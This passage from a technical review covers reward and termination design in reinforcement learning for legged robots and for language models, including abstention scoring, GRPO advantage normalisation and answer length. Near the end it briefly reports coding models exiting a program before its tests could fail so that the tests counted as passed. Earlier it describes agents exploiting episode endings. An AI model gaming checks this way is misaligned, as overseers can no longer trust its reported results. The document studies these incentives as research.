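GeCCo multiplies its penalties by a factor that starts at zero and rises with the curriculum level. A robot moves up a level if it completes at least 10 stages of contacts in an episode and down a level if it completes fewer than 5. The penalties therefore grow only after the robot has learned to earn rewards that can offset them.

Linking the penalties to performance is safer than raising them on a fixed schedule. If a robot earns 1 per step and the penalties reach 1.5 before its movements become smoother, its total reward drops to −0.5 per step, and falling becomes attractive again if the penalty for falling is below 50. In GeCCo, worse performance lowers the level and the penalties with it.

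The drawback is that the robot first learns under a different reward. With no penalty for effort or jerky movement, it may learn a fast gait that is too violent for real motors, and then have to change it as the penalties rise.

### Termination as the penalty

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, replace most penalties with a chance of losing all future rewards. (CaT stands for "Constraints as Terminations".) If the robot breaks a limit on step t, the algorithm multiplies the reward for that step and every later one by 1 − δ, where δ depends on the size of the violation:

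$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{violation of limit } i}{\text{largest recent violation of limit } i}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the highest termination probability for limit $i$. After a violation, the learning algorithm treats future rewards as partly lost, but the simulation keeps running, so the robot can still learn how to recover.

For example, the robot's torque limit is 3 newton metres. If a joint uses 3.6, the largest recent excess is 3 and $p_i$ is 0.25, then δ is 0.25 × (0.6 / 3) = 0.05. A robot with future rewards worth 50 loses 2.5. As the robot becomes more skilled, the same violation removes more reward, so the deterrent grows without any adjustment by the designer.

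The method depends on rewards that are never negative. If the robot's future rewards were worth −50, the same violation would raise its return by 2.5, so the robot could avoid losses by breaking limits. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume non-negative rewards, and note that rewards with any other lower bound can be shifted to meet this condition.

They set more than 60 limits for Solo-12, a small four-legged robot. $p_i$ was 1 throughout training for dangerous collisions and hard foot impacts, and rose from 0.05 to 0.25 for the rest. The table shows the results in simulation on flat ground, averaged over four runs. N-P3O is a more complicated method that adds a penalty for violations to the algorithm's training objective.

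| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all future rewards | 0 | Not applicable |
| Violation size counts, but every $p_i$ is 1 | 0 | Not applicable |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the strictest version failed because an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives a reward to learn from. The comparison with N-P3O is less clear because they used their own reproduction, which learned only after they turned two of the limits into rewards.

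On the real robot, CaT succeeded in 79.4% of attempts at four obstacles. It did worst at climbing stairs sideways, succeeding in only 42.5% of attempts because the robot often stayed still. A second version also required the robot to follow the commanded velocity, so standing still became a violation. This version succeeded in 85% of attempts at the sideways stairs and 90.6% overall, but it exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the first version.

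### When a time-out counts as a failure

Robot simulations also restart after a fixed time, mainly to give the robot varied experience. Many programs have treated these time-outs as terminal states, which wrongly sets the value of the robot's future rewards to zero.

If a robot earns 1 per step, never falls and can't observe the time, its true value at γ = 0.99 is 100. The algorithm normally moves its value estimate towards 1 plus 0.99 times the estimated value of the next state, but at the time limit it moves the estimate towards 1. The estimate settles at about 75 with a limit of 300 steps and about 34 with a limit of 50. A robot that falls early rarely reaches the limit, so these low targets become more common as it improves. Pardo and colleagues found that PPO often stopped improving at this point.

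They correct the error by changing when the algorithm sets the future value to zero. The target for the value estimate becomes

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the next state is terminal} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time-out} \end{cases}$$

With this update, a Hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The update also helped in a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, where old experiences in a replay buffer had badly slowed learning. Once time-outs no longer counted as endings, the buffer's size had little effect on learning.

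The corrected update suits tasks that really continue after the time-out. If the task itself has a deadline, the zero is right, but the agent needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues compare the options on a grid with goals worth 50 and 20, where each move costs 1, standing still costs nothing and an episode lasts three steps:

- An agent that can't see the clock and treats time-outs as endings heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time.
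- An agent that sees the remaining time stands still when both goals are out of reach, which is the best policy for a three-step task.
- An agent with the corrected update always heads for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy without a deadline.

A policy that receives the remaining time as an input can also learn to give up stability at the end of an episode. Pardo and colleagues trained such a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in 300-step episodes. It learned to throw the robot forward just before the time limit to gain extra distance, and the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

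*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) notes that robots that receive their task reward only at the end of an episode can learn to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would make a real robot crash. Discounting also encourages them to start late, because walking brings larger penalties than standing and later penalties count for less. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps and the robot must walk for 100 of them, with a penalty of 0.1 per step for walking and none for standing. At γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties total 6.34 if the robot leaves immediately and 0.11 if it waits until the last 100 steps, while the final reward is the same.

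Rudin and colleagues found that correcting the time-out error raised total reward by about 10% to 20%. At the time, Gym's standard interface didn't distinguish time-outs from failures, and popular training libraries didn't account for the difference. Newer software often makes this distinction. For example, LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py* lists 20-second episodes and passes time-out information to the algorithm by default.

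Other endings can also distort the value estimates. In Light-Loco-Parkour, a contact of more than 1 newton on the robot's torso normally ends the episode, but the designers sometimes switch this rule off. The critic receives a signal indicating whether the rule applies. Without this signal, the same impact would end some episodes and not others, and the critic could not predict which.

### Deliberately underestimating the end

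Kobayashi leaves the rewards alone and lowers the value of the terminal state instead. At an ending, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma V(s') - U$$

where V(s′) is the network's own estimate for the terminal state and U is never negative. At γ = 0.99 with Kobayashi's settings, U is roughly

$$0.12\left(\left|V(s')-V(s)\right| + \left|\frac{r}{1-\gamma}-V(s)\right|\right)$$

The second difference compares the current value with the value of receiving the same reward forever. Both differences are close to zero when the robot's situation has stopped changing, so almost nothing is subtracted.

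Suppose a robot gets a reward of −0.5 per step, its current state has a value of −40, and the network estimates the fallen state's value at −45. The usual target for the fall would be −0.5, which makes falling look far better than staying up. The new target is about −47, which makes falling look worse.

The table shows the results for the balancing pendulum whose rewards Kobayashi had made negative. The two algorithms are modified versions of PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC).

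| Value at the end of an episode | PPO-based | SAC-based |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 35.6 | 35.5 |
| Network's own estimate | 61.2 | 6,442.9 |
| Lowered estimate | 6,019.9 | 8,132.1 |

The network's own estimate is unreliable because the algorithm never trains it on what happens after the episode ends, but it was often good enough for the SAC-based algorithm. Lowering the estimate didn't always help. On a reaching task with negative rewards, the PPO-based algorithm scored −11.4 with the lowered estimate and −8.6 with the usual zero. On a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, the SAC-based algorithm did badly with the original estimate, the lowered estimate and zero.

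Kobayashi also tested the idea on a real robot, a chain of five joints, each driven by two motors, hanging from a bar. It had to swing as far as possible while moving its joints together. The reward was always negative, and the episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. With a terminal value of zero, the robot learned to trigger this cutoff as quickly as it could. With the network's own estimate, it kept drawing too much current because the reward contained no information about why the episodes ended. It learned to swing within the limit only with the lowered estimate, although each method had just three training runs.

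### An observer who stops the agent

A person who supervises a robot may tolerate one mistake but stop it after several. A penalty on the last action then blames that action for everything that came before. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this situation as a Termination Markov Decision Process. Each action adds a hidden cost c to a running total, and the observer stops the episode on step h with probability

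$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_1+c_2+\dots+c_h-b)}}$$

where b sets the observer's patience. With b = 6, the chance of being stopped is 0.2% per step before the agent makes any mistakes, 5% once the costs reach 3 and 50% once they reach 6.

The agent never sees these costs, but each step the observer lets it continue gives evidence about them. Tennenholtz and colleagues' algorithm, TermPG, trains three networks to predict when the observer will intervene. It uses the lowest of their cost estimates, so that uncertainty doesn't make the agent too cautious, and includes the running total in the agent's state. It also multiplies future rewards by the estimated chance of being allowed to continue. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent gains nothing by being stopped.

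The experiments used a driving game and four simplified Atari games. In one version of the driving game, the hidden costs came from collecting coins. In the other, a model trained on 512 interventions by five people decided when to stop the car. The table gives the average reward over five runs, excluding penalties. "Fixed penalty" means a constant deduction whenever the observer stops the agent, and "cost penalty" means a deduction on every step based on the estimated costs.

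| Task | No penalty | Fixed penalty | TermPG | TermPG with fixed penalty | TermPG with cost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Driving, human model | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Space Invaders | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Asterix | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

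TermPG had a higher average than the fixed penalty in all six tasks, but the margins in Asterix and in driving with the human model were small compared with the variation between runs. Adding a fixed penalty to TermPG helped only in Space Invaders. Adding a cost penalty helped in three tasks and hurt in the other three, so Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend tuning both penalties for each task.

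Most of TermPG's advantage in Breakout came from discounting future rewards by the chance of being stopped. Without that step, its score fell from 8.2 to 0.5, the same as with a fixed penalty and no cost estimates.

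## Language models: abstaining, running on and stopping early

A language model usually ends its own episode, unlike a robot, whose episode ends when it falls or when someone stops it. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can finish by choosing an end-of-text token. Training with rewards therefore affects when the model stops and whether it attempts the question at all.

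### An answer as an episode

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes answering a question as a Markov decision process. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token. The episode ends when the model outputs the end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. In maths training, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards are sparse because no earlier token receives one.

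Engineers commonly set γ to 1 in this kind of training, as Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues note in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A right answer is then worth the same after 100 tokens as after 10,000.

Searching is easier for a language model than for the robot in the stairwell corridor because the model has already learned from a large amount of text. Liu and colleagues tested six models on maths questions before any reinforcement learning. With eight tries per question, all six produced enough right answers for training to build on.

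### The confidence threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that makes it worthwhile to admit uncertainty. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

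which is above zero only if p is greater than t. This is the break-even condition again, with "I don't know" as an exit worth zero.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected reward for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

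Most exams work like the first row, giving a wrong answer the same score as a blank, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that this is one reason models keep confidently stating falsehoods.

They also suggest stating the threshold in the question. A single model can then do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above the stated threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that suits a penalty of 1 will answer too often under a penalty of 9.

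The rule works best if the model can tell which questions it is likely to get right. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and the penalty is 1. If it can't tell which answers are right, answering everything earns an average of −0.4 per question, so it should always abstain. If it can tell that it has a 55% chance on half of the questions and a 5% chance on the rest, it should answer only the first half, for an average of 0.05 per question. If it knew exactly which answers were right, it would average 0.3.

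Real models have an imperfect signal of this kind. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses the average log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. A randomly chosen right answer has a higher average than a randomly chosen wrong one in 73% to 86% of cases. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses a similar measure, the average token probability, when training a model to abstain.

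Models don't automatically use their confidence as the scoring rule requires. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the instructions stated a threshold, the model gave too little weight to its confidence. If the threshold rose by 10 percentage points, the model's confidence had to rise by about 15 points for it to stay equally willing to answer.

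### Training a model to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.5. The models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each, and another language model judged the answers.

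They also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering is better than abstaining when p is above (1 + a)/2, so each version has its own threshold. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model. The last column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score |
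|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 5.3 |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 20.8 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 |

As the formula predicts, the model abstained more as the threshold rose. When abstaining earned a reward of −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped abstaining. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0 halved the share of wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by less than four percentage points.

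Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining is best, but they compare models using the same score that this reward trains a model to maximise. If the score gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with a neutral reward 49.2. The right reward for abstaining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

The trained model also abstained selectively. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right. By contrast, a model trained by imitation to answer "I don't know" to CRAG questions it had failed abstained on 91.3% of the maths problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% before training to 2.4%.

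### How GRPO cancels the size of a penalty

Wei and colleagues trained their models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for language models. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage of answer $i$. The group's average is the baseline, so an answer that scores above it has a positive advantage, and training makes that answer more likely.

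Subtracting the mean removes any reward shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the reward scale. If only two rewards are possible, this leaves nothing of their original sizes. Fatemi and colleagues show that with k right answers in a group of N, the advantages are

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}} \text{ for a right answer and } -\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}} \text{ for a wrong one}$$

With 2 right answers out of 8, the normalized advantages are +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. They are the same whether a wrong answer scores 0 or −10, so raising the penalty to discourage mistakes has no effect.

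Liu and colleagues propose a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because they argue that doing so gives extra weight to questions that are almost always answered right or almost always answered wrong. Without the division, the advantages in the example are 0.75 and −0.25 if the penalty for an error is 0, and 8.25 and −2.75 if it is 10. The larger penalty now produces larger updates, but the advantage of a right answer is still three times the size of a wrong answer's.

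The size of the penalty does matter once the model can abstain, because there are then three possible rewards. The table shows the advantages under standard GRPO in a group with 1 right answer, 3 abstentions and 4 wrong answers.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.25 | +2.53 | 0 | −0.63 |
| 1 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| 9 | +1.16 | +0.94 | −1.00 |

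The algorithm reinforces abstaining whenever the group's average reward is below zero. With a penalty of 1, this happens if wrong answers outnumber right ones. The third row is a counterexample to Wei and colleagues' claim that groups with at least one right answer discourage abstention.

In the last row, the advantage of a right answer is barely larger than that of "I don't know", because the penalty accounts for most of the variation in the group's rewards. A large penalty for errors therefore weakens the model's incentive to find the right answer, even though a right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0.

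### Can a model learn to stop trying?

A model that is right on one attempt in five should abstain under a penalty of 1. But if practice could raise its success rate above 50%, abstaining would prevent that practice, as quitting did for the wolf.

GRPO can make frequent abstention hard to reverse. Suppose the model already abstains 99% of the time on some kind of question. If each group has eight samples, 92% of groups will contain only abstentions. Their rewards are equal, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about the question. When a group contains a single attempt, that attempt is wrong four times out of five, in which case the algorithm makes abstaining even more likely.

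The clearest case of a model learning to abstain came when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers during training with a simple rule-based program. The trained model then answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and scored −3.6, which means it got essentially none right and abstained on about 96%. The same model trained with the language model judge answered 56.6% correctly.

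A likely reason is that the simple program rejected right answers with unexpected wording. If a model is right 60% of the time but the program accepts only half of its right answers, its apparent success rate is 30%. Abstaining then maximizes its expected reward, although it could answer most questions correctly.

With the better checker, most models kept their accuracy. These are the results on CRAG for models of different sizes, where "B" stands for billions of parameters:

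| Model | Right before | Right after | Abstained before | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% | 48.9% | 7.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.1% | 38.1% | 9.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0% | 50.4% | 12.6% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 56.6% | 7.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.2% | 58.2% | 16.7% | 23.6% |

Only Qwen2.5 3B, which had the lowest accuracy before training, gave fewer correct answers after training. The other 3B model improved slightly, so a small model doesn't necessarily stop answering.

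The effect was stronger on harder questions. Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B, without giving it any documents, on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. After training, the model abstained on 91% of the questions, and its share of right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. It had answered 77% wrongly before training, so abstaining was usually better than answering. The experiment doesn't show whether more practice would have taught the model to answer more questions correctly.

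### Why failed answers get longer

Models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning continues. Part of this increase may come from how the algorithms spread a penalty over the tokens of an answer, though many researchers have interpreted it as a sign of deeper reasoning.

GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token's share is −0.0058 in a 100-token answer and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. Liu and colleagues argue that this pushes the model towards longer answers when it is wrong. When it is right, the same division favours short answers, because each token gets more of the credit. They found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

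Fatemi and colleagues find a related effect in PPO. The algorithm estimates how much each token contributed to the result, and a parameter λ reduces the influence of the final reward on tokens further from the end. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the last token receives the full signal, the one before it 95%, and a token 100 places back less than 1%. If R is the difference between the final reward and the value the model expected just before the end, the signals add up to at most R/(1 − λ), or 20R. Averaged over an answer of T tokens, they come to about

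$$\frac{R}{T\,(1-\lambda)}$$

With R = −0.5, the average is −0.01 for 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for 10,000. This calculation assumes the value estimates change little from one token to the next.

With γ = 1, a long failed response has the same return as a short one, so the preference for longer failures comes entirely from the training algorithm. With γ below 1, postponing the penalty would also raise the return, as it does for a robot that delays a crash.

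The two groups disagree about why GRPO would lengthen answers after failures. Fatemi and colleagues point out that a longer answer has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor, so dividing by length doesn't by itself explain the effect. They argue instead that a negative advantage makes every token in a failed answer less likely, including the end-of-text token, so the model becomes more likely to continue past that point.

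In the most direct test, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, so the rewards did not favour any length. The answers still grew longer, and PPO's loss fell as their length increased.

Wrong answers are also longer than right ones in ordinary use. Before this training, the same model averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers and 11,519 for wrong ones on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Hard problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

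*R²PO* (2026) compares answer lengths before and after 100 steps of GRPO training. On 100 school maths problems, wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right answers stayed at 212. The direction of the change fits the theory, but the change and the sample are both small.

Responses sometimes grow longer simply because the model repeats itself. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) describes unstable training runs in which models did this until they reached the length limit. Fatemi and colleagues count endless repetition among the dead-ends a model can reach.

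### Keeping answers short without a length penalty

Dr. GRPO also divides by a constant instead of by the length of each answer. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At first, answers grew longer as rewards rose under both algorithms, but only GRPO's answers kept growing after the rewards had almost levelled off. Wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter under Dr. GRPO, with no loss of accuracy.

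Fatemi and colleagues instead add a second phase of training on problems that the model solves at least occasionally, because positive rewards favour short answers for the same reason that negative rewards favour long ones. Eight such problems were enough to shorten answers considerably. The table shows the results for the model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
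|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but only because of the large gain on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell slightly on all three maths tests. A larger model with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Fatemi and colleagues chose which saved versions of the models to report by looking for short answers with reasonable accuracy, so the results may be somewhat too favourable.

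### Learning only from mistakes

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that a language model trained only on penalties learned to solve more maths problems. This may be surprising, given that penalties can make a wolf learn something as useless as running into a boulder.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 7,500 problems, with eight sampled answers for each. One version was trained only to make wrong answers less likely, and another only to make right answers more likely. Both were tested on Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 also depends on how varied the answers are.

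| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

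The model trained only on wrong answers did almost as well as those trained with PPO and GRPO when given one try per problem, and its answers stayed as varied as the original model's. The model trained only on right answers became more accurate, but its answers became less varied, so with 256 tries it solved fewer problems than before training. AIME has only 30 problems, so a 3.3-point difference in its last column is one problem.

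Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by examining the update at a single token. Suppose the model's next token is a number, with probability 0.5 for "6", 0.3 for "7" and 0.2 for "2". If it writes "6" and is wrong, the update lowers the score of "6" by an amount proportional to 0.25 and raises the scores of "7" and "2" by amounts proportional to 0.15 and 0.10. The alternatives gain in proportion to how likely they already were, so the model falls back on what it learned from text. If it writes "7" and is right, the update raises "7" by 0.21 and lowers "6" by 0.15 and "2" by 0.06, on the same scale, which also makes any other route to a right answer less likely.

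Learning from penalties also stops once the model makes no more mistakes, while learning from rewards keeps concentrating probability on answers that are already right. Chung and colleagues' two-action example showed the same contrast, since always-positive updates can commit an agent to whichever action it tried first.

The model doesn't learn to quit, because quitting doesn't reduce its penalty. The wolf could end its time penalties by hitting a boulder, but here there is no penalty per token, and stopping without a right answer brings the same −1 as any other mistake. Only a right answer avoids the penalty. If the designer added an "I don't know" option worth zero, a model trained only on penalties would score zero for either a right answer or an abstention, so training would not favor the right answer.

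The method depends on what the model already knows, and Zhu and colleagues recommend it for models with strong prior knowledge. Both models they trained were Qwen models. Penalties can also lengthen answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO tends to favour longer outputs when it trains only on wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer answers than models trained only on right ones.

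### Stopping too early

A designer who wants shorter answers can also subtract a small amount from the reward for every token. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a model may end its answer early to avoid this step penalty instead of solving the problem.

The difficulty is that some questions need more reasoning than others. As an invented example, suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, and the model can stop after 500 tokens or keep reasoning.

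| Question | Right after 500 tokens | Right after more reasoning | Reasoning pays if the penalty per 1,000 tokens is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 96% after 2,000 tokens | 0.007 |
| Medium | 60% | 80% after 2,000 tokens | 0.13 |
| Hard | 5% | 50% after 8,000 tokens | 0.06 |

A penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens makes the model use fewer tokens on the easy question and doesn't change its behavior on the medium one, but it makes the model give up on the hard one. A penalty of 0.05 works for all three. A harder question that needed 20,000 tokens to reach the same 50% would require a penalty below 0.023.

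On questions that the model can't yet solve, GRPO turns even a tiny length penalty into a strong push to stop early, because it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and their lengths range evenly from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the rewards differ by at most 0.07, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the shortest answer an advantage of +1.53 and the longest −1.53. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages.

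Fatemi and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind without any explicit length penalty. They used GRPO to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it couldn't solve. Every reward was zero, so every advantage was zero, and only the KL penalty for moving away from the original model still influenced training. The model was soon writing answers of fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues think this happened because shorter answers incur a smaller KL penalty, which would then act like a penalty on each token. Under PPO, the same model's answers to problems it couldn't solve had grown longer.

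Newer methods try to shorten answers only where this is safe. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first trains a model to reason well, then rewards brevity only on problems where every sampled answer is right. The model therefore gains nothing by stopping sooner on problems it still sometimes gets wrong.

*Learning When to Stop* (2025) compares the lengths of correct answers to the same question and sets length penalties that average zero. For example, if three correct answers have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, their rewards might change by +0.1, 0 and −0.1. These changes add up to zero, so the group's total reward can rise only if more answers are correct. The method also rewards longer reasoning on difficult questions.

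The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes other designs that are more lenient on hard questions. Some set a larger token budget for harder questions. Another lowers the reward for a right answer as it gets longer but raises the reward for a wrong answer as it gets longer. This removes the incentive to fail quickly, but it gives the model a reason to run on when it is stuck.

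Some coding models have also learned to exploit a faulty checker by exiting the program before its tests could fail, so that the tests counted as passed.

Language models that search the web or run code face the same trade-off if the designer penalizes each tool call or turn. Suppose a search subtracts 0.05 from the reward and a right answer adds 1. If a model uses search results badly, searching might raise its chance of a right answer by only 2 percentage points, which lowers its expected reward. With practice, the same search might add 30 points, but a model that has stopped searching gets no practice. This is a prediction from the break-even condition rather than a measured result. If it is correct, a designer should add the penalty only after the model has learned to use its tools well.
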